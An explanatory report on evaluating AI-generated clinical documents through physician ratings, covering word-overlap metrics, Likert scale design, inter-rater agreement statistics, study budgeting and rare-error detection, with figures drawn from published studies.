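# Expert rating of AI-generated medical text: cost, reliability and the design of Likert scales

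## How clinicians rate generated medical text

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now draft many of the documents that doctors used to write alone. In most studies of their quality, a clinician, usually a physician, reads the text and scores its qualities on a short scale, typically from 1 to 5. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024) call human evaluation the gold standard but also describe it as slow, costly and dependent on people with little time to spare.

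The texts differ in length and purpose. A visit note records one consultation. In *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), models wrote visit notes from the conversation between doctor and patient. A discharge summary covers a whole hospital stay, and *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares summaries by physicians and by large language models for 100 stays. Emergency departments write shorter discharge notes for patients who go straight home, and handoff notes for those who move to a ward. In radiology, raters often assess the impression, the brief conclusion that ends a scan report. Answers to patients' questions are for readers with no medical training.

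### Why word overlap does not settle quality

A computer can score text for almost nothing. The best-known method is ROUGE, a family of metrics that count the words a generated text shares with a reference text, usually written by a human. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, and calculates what fraction of the text it makes up.

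Metrics that count shared words fail quite easily on medical language. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which report the same finding but share only the word "no". Deleting "no" from the first phrase reverses its meaning but keeps two thirds of its words. A newer metric, BERTScore, compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so it handles paraphrase better, but it can also give a high score to a plausible but false statement.

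The reference text is itself a problem. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* notes that it is only one of many acceptable summaries. It may also contain things no model could have known. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 single facts and had a language model check each one against the earlier notes in the record. Only 18.8% had support there. The rest are not necessarily wrong, since they may reflect decisions on the day of discharge, talks with the patient or the physician's own synthesis. But a model that reproduced every supported fact would still recover less than a fifth of the reference. ROUGE-L also tracked agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than agreement on the supported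 ones.

Overlap and clinical judgment can point in opposite directions. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reported a ROUGE-2 score of 0.322 for a model's handoff notes and 0.088 for physicians' notes. Three emergency physicians then rated notes for 50 patients and scored the physicians' versions higher on all five qualities, from completeness to usefulness. The likely explanation is dull. The reference notes came from the same edited collection that the team had used to train the model, so the model had learned their style, and physicians writing during a shift had not. (The three raters had helped to edit that collection, which if anything should have tilted them towards the model.)

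The metrics still agree with clinicians to some extent. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.325 with physicians' scores and BERTScore 0.406, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For reports on dental and jaw scans, *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) gives correlations with clinicians' preferences of a little over 0.5 in absolute value. In *RadEval* (2025), ROUGE, BLEU (a close relative) and BERTScore did not track the number of significant errors that radiologists counted when all reports were pooled, but BLEU and BERTScore did among competing reports on the same study. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, describe a similar problem with news text, a 2019 experiment in which ROUGE had no significant correlation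 with either the relevance or the faithfulness of summaries. These metrics can serve as a rough filter, but a physician still has to check whether a note is safe.

### One rating from start to finish

Most of the work in a rating is reading. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, asked 21 emergency physicians to judge one-sentence patient summaries like those that open an emergency note. For each case, the rater first read the patient's age, sex and main complaint, plus up to seven notes from an earlier hospital stay, which averaged about 5,600 words in total. The rater then saw two unlabeled summaries side by side in random order, one by the original physician and one by a model, and scored each from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether the facts were correct and free of fabrication, whether the summary captured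 everything clinically relevant, and how informative it would be for real decisions.

In a study from a Seoul hospital, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could save emergency physicians time without making their discharge notes worse. Six physicians wrote notes for the same 50 cases, first manually and then, after an hour's break, by editing a draft from the model. Median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.0. This produced a manual note and an assisted note from every physician for each case, in addition to the model's unedited draft.

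Three senior emergency physicians who had written none of the notes did the rating. A screen showed them the three versions together, in random order and labelled only A, B and C, and they scored each from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, conciseness and clinical utility. (Song and colleagues do not say in the main article whether the raters also had the patient's record in front of them, and without it correctness is hard to judge.) Fifty cases, six writers and three versions make 900 notes on the screen, with each draft coming round six times. Three raters turn that into 2,700 ratings of four scores each. Averaging over raters, writers and cases reduces the lot to twelve numbers:

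| Mean score, 1 to 5 | Manual note | Model's draft | Assisted note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Assisted notes averaged 4.23 for completeness and manual notes 4.03. Because raters score in whole points, this gap of 0.20 is equivalent to about one rating in five rising by one point. With 900 ratings per version, Song and colleagues found the gap statistically significant. They were concerned that raters might have come to recognise the recurring drafts, so they repeated the analysis on only the first 50 cases each rater saw, which left 150 ratings per version. The gap was slightly larger, at 4.43 against 4.20, but no longer significant (P = .06).

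Other comparisons have found even smaller differences. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch evaluation of 292 discharge letters, found that reviewers rated the model's letter and the physician's as equivalent in 88.4% of cases for completeness and 97.6% for correctness. Golchini and colleagues found a larger difference of 0.78 of a point for accuracy, in the model's favour. But a team that plans its study around a difference of that size will probably miss one of 0.20.

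### Likert items, scales and anchors

The American psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the 1-to-5 format in 1932 to measure social attitudes. He gave people a set of statements about one subject and asked how strongly they approved or disapproved of each, in five steps. He numbered the steps and measured each person's attitude by adding up their numbers.

A Likert item is a single statement with its answer options, and a Likert scale is the whole set of items, summed or averaged. Medical studies tend to call both a scale. Song and colleagues' "Likert scale" is four items reported separately, while Golchini and colleagues also averaged their three items into an overall score, which is closer to what Likert had in mind. Combining items helps because the quirks of single answers partly cancel out, provided the items measure roughly the same thing. The items in the Seoul study did not quite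 do so, and a total would have hidden that the model's draft came first for completeness but last for conciseness.

An anchor is a written description of a point on the scale. On Hartman and colleagues' quality scale, 1 meant unacceptable and 5 meant excellent, so each physician had to decide what "excellent" meant. On their safety scale, 1 meant a life-threatening risk and 5 meant no identified risk. The safety anchors give raters something to check, since two physicians who disagree can at least argue about what would happen to the patient.

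Even good anchors only put the points in order. Nobody knows whether the step from 5 to 4 on that safety item is as large as the step from 2 to 1, and clinically it would be odd if it were. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, the example in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, has the same property. It ranks minerals by which scratches which, and equal steps on it do not represent equal differences in hardness. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, observe that relabeling the five points of an item as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would lose no information.

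That relabelling can change which system has the higher average. Suppose system A writes two notes that both earn a 4, while system B writes one that earns a 5 and one that earns a 2. With the usual labels, A has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.5. With the other labels, B does, 21.5 to 16, though the notes are the same. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers on text generation treated the steps of their Likert scales as equal, and only one of the 38 gave a reason.

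Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that averages can reverse a rater's true preference even when the rater feels the steps on the scale are equal, because ratings must be rounded to whole numbers. For example, a rater might privately value both of A's notes at 4.0 and B's notes at 3.1 and 4.1, then round up. A's average stays at 4.0, but B's rises from 3.6 to 4.5. In their proof, such a reversal can happen only when the systems' true averages are within a point of each other, and most clinical studies compare systems that close.

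Methodologists have long disagreed about how much it matters in practice to treat the steps between Likert scores as equal, and Syiem and Velloso do not take a side. Some methodologists consider averages of summed scales robust enough. There is much wider agreement that single items, which most clinical studies report, should not be analysed with methods that assume equal steps. Song and colleagues used rank-based tests, but one of them, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, subtracts scores before ranking them and so still makes this assumption. Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative link models, which use only the order of the categories.

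An easier precaution is to report the full distribution of scores, as Hartman and colleagues did. The distribution of their safety scores is more worrying than the means, which look only mildly different at 4.06 for the model's notes and 4.50 for the physicians'. The model's notes were rated at level 2, one step above life-threatening, in 11 of 150 ratings, compared with 1 of 150 for the physicians' notes.

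### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from who scored them or when. If three physicians score the same notes separately and put them in much the same order, reliability is high. Validity is whether the scores measure what they should, such as clinical safety, and reliable scores can still be invalid.

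In the Seoul study, Song and colleagues audited the model's 50 drafts and found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Three physicians rating that draft without the patient's record could all give it a 5 for correctness, because it reads well and nothing in it looks odd. They could give it the same score a week later. Their agreement would be perfect, even though the draft records a treatment that never took place.

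Access to the record would fix that rating, but averaging would still hide the error. If all three raters caught the invented splint and gave the draft a 1 instead of a 5, the mean correctness of the 50 drafts would drop by only 0.08. A mean mostly measures how accurate the typical note is. Hospitals also need to know how often a note is dangerously wrong, which can be too often even when the mean is high. The three raters also agreed least on correctness, with a reliability of 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for conciseness.

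### Price, disagreement and the number of texts

Three limits shape nearly every study. The most obvious is the cost of each rating, which is mostly the cost of the clinician's reading time. Golchini and colleagues drew 300 cases but obtained completed reviews for only 111, because each physician took on between one and ten. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* reports that clinician rating was infeasible for lack of time and experts, so the study used a version of ROUGE instead.

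Raters also disagree. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, attending physicians gave the same score 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality being rated, and came within one point of each other 63% to 88% of the time. With that much disagreement, a handful of ratings is too few to detect a true gap of 0.20.

The remaining limit is the number of texts. A model that writes well about a sprained ankle may do poorly with a patient who has seen three specialists. Adding raters to the same 50 cases makes the scores for those cases more reliable, but it adds little information about how the model would do with other patients. Only new cases provide that, and a clinician has to read another record for each one.

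## The statistics of raters, texts and reliability

The number of ratings a study needs depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from the texts and how much from the raters. Researchers assess this by having two or more people rate the same texts and checking how closely their scores match.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same score. It depends heavily on what counts as the same. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, the attending physicians' agreement roughly doubled when scores one point apart counted as a match. Raters also agree by chance. If two physicians independently gave a high score to a random 90% of notes and a low score to the rest, they would agree on 82% of the notes on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

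Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for luck in 1960. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement to expect if the two raters scored independently. To find pₑ, multiply the shares of texts that the two raters put in each category, then add up the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two physicians rate 100 notes, and nearly all the scores are high:

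| | Physician B: 4 or 5 | Physician B: 3 or lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A: 4 or 5 | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Physician A: 3 or lower | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

If two raters each call 94 of 100 notes good and 6 poor, and they agree on 90 notes, the agreement expected by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.11. If they had agreed on 45 good notes and 45 poor ones, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.80.

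Real data can also produce a low kappa despite high agreement. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary ophthalmologists who judged whether the eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but 52 of those agreements were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues split the 53 agreements more evenly between "yes" and "no" in a hypothetical table, kappa rose to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that the imbalance can come from the cases or from a rater who habitually favours one category. In medical text evaluation, either good notes or lenient physicians would lower kappa in the same way.

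The low kappa in the table is informative, although statisticians call this a paradox. Each physician marked six notes as poor, but they agreed on only one of them. Kowalska and colleagues advise reporting agreement separately for each category. For the poor notes, this is twice the number that both physicians marked as poor, divided by the sum of the numbers that each marked as poor. That gives 2/12, or 17%, compared with 95% for the good notes. If the purpose of the study is to find poor notes, the 17% is the figure to worry about. Kappa cannot support a comparison between two studies with very different shares of good notes.

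Randolph's kappa uses the same formula but sets pₑ to 1/q, where q is the number of categories, as if chance would spread scores evenly over the scale. With two categories it equals 2pₒ − 1, so the table above gives 0.80. Extra categories raise it even if nobody uses them, so 90% exact agreement on a five-point scale gives 0.875 even when no rater uses the bottom three points. Gwet's AC1 stayed very close to the observed agreement in the most lopsided example in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. A paper that reports "kappa" without naming the version could therefore mean 0.11 or 0.80 for the same scores.

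Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. It is based on the share of rater pairs that agree on each text. If three physicians score a note 5, 5 and 4, one of the three pairs agrees. The average of these shares over all texts is pₒ, and pₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings. In the table above, Fleiss' kappa is also 0.11, because each physician uses every category as often as the other does.

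In their basic forms, these measures treat a 5 against a 4 as no better than a 5 against a 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha does so too, and it can handle any number of raters and missing ratings, which is useful when each physician has time for only part of the sample. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same text, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole study. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered categories every mismatch counts as 1, for scales with equal steps it is the squared difference, and a further version uses only the order of the scores. Skewed scores make Dₑ small, so they lower alpha as well. In the table it is 0.12.

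### The intraclass correlation

Studies with numerical scores often report an intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* gives the model behind one common form. Each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the text, an effect of the rater and a residual. Call the variances of the last three T, S and E. T measures how much the texts really differ, and S how much raters differ in strictness. E covers everything else, such as one physician's particular dislike of one particular note, or plain inconsistency. The ICC is T as a share of the total, and there are four main ways to calculate it:

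| | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | T / (T + E) | T / (T + S + E) |
| Mean of k raters | T / (T + E/k) | T / (T + (S + E)/k) |

Measures of consistency ignore differences in how strictly raters score. If one physician always scores a point lower than another, they still put the notes in the same order. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, strictness hardly matters for picking the highest-rated items, but it does matter for a cut-off on the scale. A hospital that accepts only notes with an average score of 4 or more therefore needs to measure absolute agreement rather than consistency.

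*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data in which three human raters score 120 short written requests by learners of English from 0 to 5. T is 0.871, S is 0.145 and E is 0.391. For one rater, the ICC is 0.69 for consistency and 0.62 for absolute agreement. For the mean of three raters, it is 0.87 and 0.83. All four values describe the same 360 ratings. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the ICC, so an ICC means little unless its form is reported.

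The ICC also depends on which texts are in the sample. If all the notes are about equally good, T shrinks and the ICC falls, even when the raters are as careful as before. If T were 0.1 and E stayed the same, the ICC of 0.69 above would fall to 0.20. Estimates can also be negative. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, the single-rater ICC for whether summaries were free of inaccurate or misleading information was 0.184 for one model and −0.059 for another. An ICC near zero means the scores contain almost no shared information about which summaries are better.

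Small samples make reliability estimates imprecise. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated summaries, and the panel ICCs were moderate for most qualities, but the confidence intervals for four of the five qualities started between 0.25 and 0.34. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cites advice to use at least 30 varied observations and three raters.

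### From one rater to a panel

The difference between the single-rater and panel forms is large enough to change a study's conclusion. The formula that connects them, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, takes a few lines to derive. Let R be the reliability of one rating, so that R = T / (T + E), with E now standing for all the error in one rating. If k raters make independent errors, averaging their scores leaves T as it was and divides the error variance by k:

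Rₖ = T / (T + E/k) = kT / (kT + E)

Now measure the variances in units where T + E = 1. Then T = R and E = 1 − R, and substituting these gives

Rₖ = kR / (kR + 1 − R) = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Suppose a study reports an ICC of 0.791 for the mean of five raters, which most readers would take as good agreement. Solving the formula for R, the reliability of a single rater, gives 0.791 / (5 − 4 × 0.791), or about 0.43. More than half of the variation in one physician's scores is therefore noise. The panel average is still fairly reliable, but if a hospital later has one physician check each note, the reliability of those ratings will be about 0.43.

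The formula can also give the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability. Reaching 0.8 requires 6 raters (5.3 before rounding up) if a single rater's reliability is 0.43, and 25 if it is 0.138.

Published pairs of figures fit the formula well. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers had a single-rater ICC of 0.73, "substantial" by the usual labels, and a panel ICC of 0.91, "almost perfect". The formula gives 0.915. In the lay summaries of radiology reports, 0.184 became 0.310 and 0.360 became 0.529, about what the formula gives for two raters. Either ICC can be the right one to report. The appraisal used the panel ICC because it worked with the reviewers' average. But a panel ICC does not measure agreement between individuals, and *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* wrongly concluded from an average-score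 ICC that agreement among its five medical experts was high.

Spearman-Brown assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all raters give longer notes higher scores regardless of content, this shared bias is counted as part of the true score T, and the reliability goes up. Kishore built such a bias into the simulated scores of language models, and none of the reliability or agreement measures detected it.

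### What determines the precision of an average

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates error by source, whereas Spearman-Brown treats it as a single quantity. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes the theory's two steps. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates how much variance comes from each source, such as texts or raters. A decision study, or D-study, uses these estimates to predict how precise a different design would be.

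Most evaluations want the average score of a system. If k raters all score the same n texts, the variance of that average is

T/n + S/k + E/(nk)

T was the signal in the ICC, where the aim was to tell texts apart, but it is noise in a system's average, because a different sample of patients would have given a different average.

Only the first and last terms shrink as a study adds texts. With Kishore's numbers, a study with three raters has a standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) of 0.26 points with 50 texts and 0.22 points with 500. Almost all the remaining error comes from whether the three raters happen to be strict or lenient.

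Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds the same problem when language models do the scoring. The choice of judge adds error that scoring more texts does not reduce, so confidence intervals that ignore this error become more misleading as the sample grows. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

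Comparisons between two systems are easier. If the same physicians score both systems' notes for the same patients, a strict physician lowers both averages equally, so strictness cancels out of the difference. The difficulty of each case cancels too. What remains is the variation in the gap itself. System A may be better on simple cases and worse on complicated ones, and one physician may prefer A's style more than another does. The formula keeps its shape, but the three variances now describe the gap:

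T′/n + S′/k + E′/(nk)

T′ is how much the true gap varies between cases, S′ how much it varies between raters, and E′ is the rest. S′ is probably much smaller than S, but it does not have to be zero. A physician who dislikes long notes will mark down the wordier system every time, and more cases will not average that away. (A team that wants a conclusion only about these particular physicians can drop the term. Most teams want one that would hold for their colleagues too.)

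Researchers usually aim for a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. With the standard 5% significance threshold, this requires a standard error of at most the difference divided by 2.8. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, detecting a difference half as large takes four times the sample. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same rule to preferences between two texts. If raters prefer one system 60% of the time, a study needs roughly 200 independent judgments to detect the preference, and at 55% it needs roughly 800.

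Suppose T′ and E′ are both 0.5 and S′ is 0.04, so that physicians' personal gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. One physician scores both notes for each case. Detecting a gap of 0.78, which Golchini and colleagues found for accuracy, requires 16 cases and three physicians. Detecting a gap of 0.20 requires 322 cases if 20 physicians share them and 907 if ten do, and three physicians could not detect it with any number of cases.

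### Dividing a fixed budget

Let a rating cost $25 of a physician's time, and let the budget be $7,500. That pays for 300 ratings of one system. With Kishore's variances, the standard error of the average depends on how the team distributes them:

| Texts | Raters in total | Ratings per text | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 6 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 0.23 |
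| 300 | 3 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 10 | 1 | 0.14 |

In the first four rows every rater scores every text, and the best designs are in the middle, with about seven raters. In the last two rows the raters divide the texts among themselves. With ten raters, each physician does 30 ratings and the total cost is the same under either design, but dividing the texts lowers the standard error from 0.21 to 0.14 because the study covers 300 patients instead of 30.

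For a given number of ratings and raters, the rater and residual terms are the same however the team arranges the work. Only T/n changes, and it is smallest when every rating goes to a new text. The table also shows that having fewer raters per text is different from having fewer raters overall. Three physicians who split 300 texts among them do hardly better than three who all score the same 100.

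Preparing a case can also cost money, for example when someone has to extract and de-identify the record. The best number of ratings per text is then √((E/T) × (cost of a case / cost of a rating)). If E and T are equal and a case costs as much as four ratings, the best number is two.

An experiment in *GENIE* (2021), a platform for human evaluation of generated text, supports rating more texts once each rather than fewer texts several times. Three crowd workers scored each of a model's answers to 360 school science questions, and the team repeated this on three different weekdays. In simulations that used a third of the ratings, one rating each for three times as many answers gave visibly less variable results than three ratings per answer, on both yes/no and five-point scales.

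Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a related theorem for yes/no labels. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is a better way to find the more accurate of two classifiers (programs that sort items into two classes) than taking a majority vote over several labels per item. In a simplified version of the argument, a majority vote of three makes each label more accurate, which strengthens the signal by a factor of at most 1.5, while labelling three times as many items strengthens it by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The proof covers only large budgets, but a numerical search over nearly five billion settings found no exception for smaller ones. The result can fail if new items are expensive or if labelling errors favour the worse classifier.

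### When many ratings per text are worth the money

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They fitted a simulator to sets of human ratings, such as judgments of how toxic a social media comment is, and examined when a significance test could detect the difference between a near-perfect model and a slightly worse one. With mean absolute error as the metric, detecting the difference took at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could be better than spreading them over more items.

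The difference comes from the metric. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's score and the raters' average for each item. Noise in these distances does not cancel out, because a distance is never negative. Suppose model A always matches the true consensus, model B is always 0.2 points off, and single ratings scatter around the consensus with a standard deviation of 1. With one rating per text, A's average distance is 0.80 and B's is 0.81. Adding more texts makes these averages more precise but leaves them nearly equal. With 25 ratings per text, the averages are 0.16 and 0.23, and the gap is much easier to detect.

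Homan and colleagues found the reverse for a metric that only counts which model is closer on each item, where adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found a similar difference between metrics with categorical labels. For toxic comments, accuracy against the majority label reached significance with 2,500 ratings, at one rating per comment. A metric that compares the full spread of labels needed only 1,000 ratings, but at 120 per comment.

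So the right design depends on what the study wants to know. If a hospital wants to know which of two systems writes better notes on average, it should collect more cases. If a team wants to check how closely an automated judge matches the clinicians' consensus on each individual note, it needs a good estimate of that consensus, and so several ratings per note. Twenty-five physicians per note is out of reach for nearly everyone. (The toxicity data came from crowds of lay people judging a question with no agreed right answer, so the exact number may not carry over to medicine anyway.)

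In these simulations, Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tracked who gave each rating. In the toxicity data, where the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, this raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The increase reflects the rater term in the variance formula. That term should cause at least as much trouble in clinical studies, where a handful of physicians often do all the rating.

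A study that collects only one rating per text cannot measure agreement between raters. GENIE could not use disagreement to spot careless workers, so it mixed in test questions with known answers. A clinical team can have every rater score part of the sample, perhaps 30 notes for three physicians, and spread the remaining ratings over new cases.

### What an average hides

An average rating can be precise and still be the wrong measure. If system A's notes receive 96 fives and 4 ones, and system B's receive 84 fives and 16 fours, both systems average 4.84, but A is much worse if a 1 means a dangerous error.

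The cardiac surgery summaries are a milder case. Of the surgeons' 150 ratings, 17 were a 1 and 18 were a 2, although the mean correctness of 3.56 looks acceptable. Most of these low ratings came from cases that the raters had initially read as errors in the postoperative dates. The study concluded that the ratings supported using the summaries as drafts for a clinician to check.

Ordinal regression is the usual alternative to averaging. The cumulative link models that Syiem and Velloso recommend are of this kind. They assume that a rater has an impression of quality on a continuous scale, and that four cut-points divide it into the five scores. In the most common version,

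log-odds(score ≤ j) = cⱼ − (system + text + rater)

where cⱼ is the cut-point above score j. The cut-points can be any distance apart, so the step from 1 to 2 can be much larger than the step from 4 to 5. The rater term handles strictness, and the system term says how far one system's scores are shifted relative to another's.

This solves the problem of unequal steps, but it does not make the model sensitive to danger. The common version assumes that a better system is better by the same amount at every cut-point. A and B violate that assumption because A has both more fives and more ones. A rank-sum test, which is closely related to the model and also uses only the order of the scores, ranks A above B (p < 0.01), even though A produced four dangerous notes. The two systems have the same average, and neither the average nor the ordinal analysis takes into account how disastrous a score of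 1 is.

Interval methods, which assume equal steps between scores, are still useful. For example, the simple formulas of generalizability theory make a budget calculation possible. Kishore recommends checking the results against an ordinal model when many scores fall at the end of a short scale, as they often do with clinical notes. For safety, a team should also count the low scores separately and analyse them as a yes/no outcome. Some ordinal models allow a different effect at each cut-point, but four low scores provide little data for fitting them.

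### Rare errors and the rule of three

Counting serious errors directly takes a lot of text. If a system makes a serious error in a share p of its notes, the probability that n random notes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

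p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if physicians read 300 notes and find no serious errors, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 1%. A hospital that produces 10,000 notes a year could still have up to about 100 with a serious error. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the physicians would have to read 3,000 notes and find no serious errors.

The n in the rule is the number of texts, so if three physicians each read the same 100 notes, the bound is 3% even though they produce 300 ratings. The rule also assumes that the raters catch every error. If they notice only half of the serious ones, finding none in 300 notes gives a bound of 2%. A second reader may then be worth paying for, because they can find errors the first one missed.

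Small studies provide very little information about such errors. If 1% of notes contain a serious error, a sample of 50 will include none of them about six times in ten. Detecting a difference between two systems with serious error rates of 1% and 2%, with 80% power, takes about 2,300 notes from each. At $25 per rating, this would cost about $115,000, compared with about $16,000 for the 322 cases that were enough to find a gap of 0.20 in the average score.

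## What published studies do and what their ratings cost

Most published evaluations are much smaller than the designs in the previous section. Few report how much time or money the ratings took, but those that do give enough information for a rough budget.

### Small panels and few texts

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies from 2023 to July 2025 in which people judged health-related text by language models. ("Reliability" here means that readers can trust the text, which is different from the reliability of scores.) Of these studies, 47 used five or fewer raters, including 22 that used only one or two. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty.

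Five-point Likert scales were the most common format, used in 24 studies. In 23 studies, the researchers wrote their own scoring scheme. Only two studies relied entirely on a validated instrument, meaning a questionnaire tested in earlier research. Another 14 combined several methods, some including an established scale.

Of the 71 studies, 56 rated accuracy in some form, but only 12 rated potential harm. Five studies did not define the qualities they scored. Others defined "usefulness" so differently that Yang and colleagues had to count it as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on the study. The limitation researchers mentioned most often in their own work was the subjectivity of the ratings.

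Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare*, found similar habits in 142 studies published between January 2018 and February 2024. Most had 20 raters or fewer and covered 100 texts or fewer. The medians for the main uses are lower still:

| Use of the model | Median raters | Median texts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 2 | 22 |
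| Medical exams and education | 3 | 50 |
| Patient education | 4 | 48 |
| Answers to patients' questions | 3 | 50 |

Decision support has the smallest numbers in the table, although bad answers can do the most damage there. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified raters are harder to recruit for it. Even if two physicians find no serious errors in 22 texts, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as one in eight. Studies with more raters also tended to have fewer texts, as one would expect if most teams can put in about the same total effort.

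Only 41 of the 142 studies stated that the raters did not know who or what had written each text, and 80 gave no information either way. Too few described their rater training for Tam and colleagues to judge whether it was adequate. They counted 17 studies that used a t-test to compare averages, but only five that used Cohen's kappa and three that used an ICC to measure agreement between raters. Some teams may have measured agreement in other ways, but many evidently tested for differences between systems without checking whether their raters agreed.

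Neither review can show whether small panels led to wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues did not appraise the quality of the studies, which is normal for a scoping review (a survey of what research exists), and Tam and colleagues counted methods without testing how well they worked. The totals therefore do not distinguish a careful study with two raters from a careless one. Yang and colleagues also excluded 138 reports that dealt mainly with choosing, optimising or developing models, and clinical documentation appears in their sample only from 2025. Their counts are therefore more informative about chatbot answers than about discharge summaries.

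### How long a rating takes

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) has the most useful record of rating time. Seven physicians used its new nine-item questionnaire, PDSQI-9, for 779 ratings of model-written summaries at a health system based in Wisconsin. For each rating, they read notes from three to five earlier visits, with a median total of 2,971 words, and then a summary of about 330 words. The median time per rating was 10.9 minutes for the five junior physicians and 9.8 minutes for the two senior physicians, who each had at least ten years of experience. The two groups' scores did not differ detectably on the 48 summaries compared, so using junior physicians, who usually cost less, may reduce a study's budget.

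Reading 3,300 words in 10.9 minutes requires a pace of about 300 words a minute, even if choosing the scores takes no time. The physicians probably skimmed some of the notes, and a rater who skims can miss a single line that contradicts the summary. The records in Golchini and colleagues' emergency study averaged about 5,600 words, which would take more than 18 minutes to read at the same pace.

Reading is probably the larger part of the work. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7.1 minutes just to read and absorb a simulated primary care record, with times ranging from less than a minute and a half to 20 minutes.

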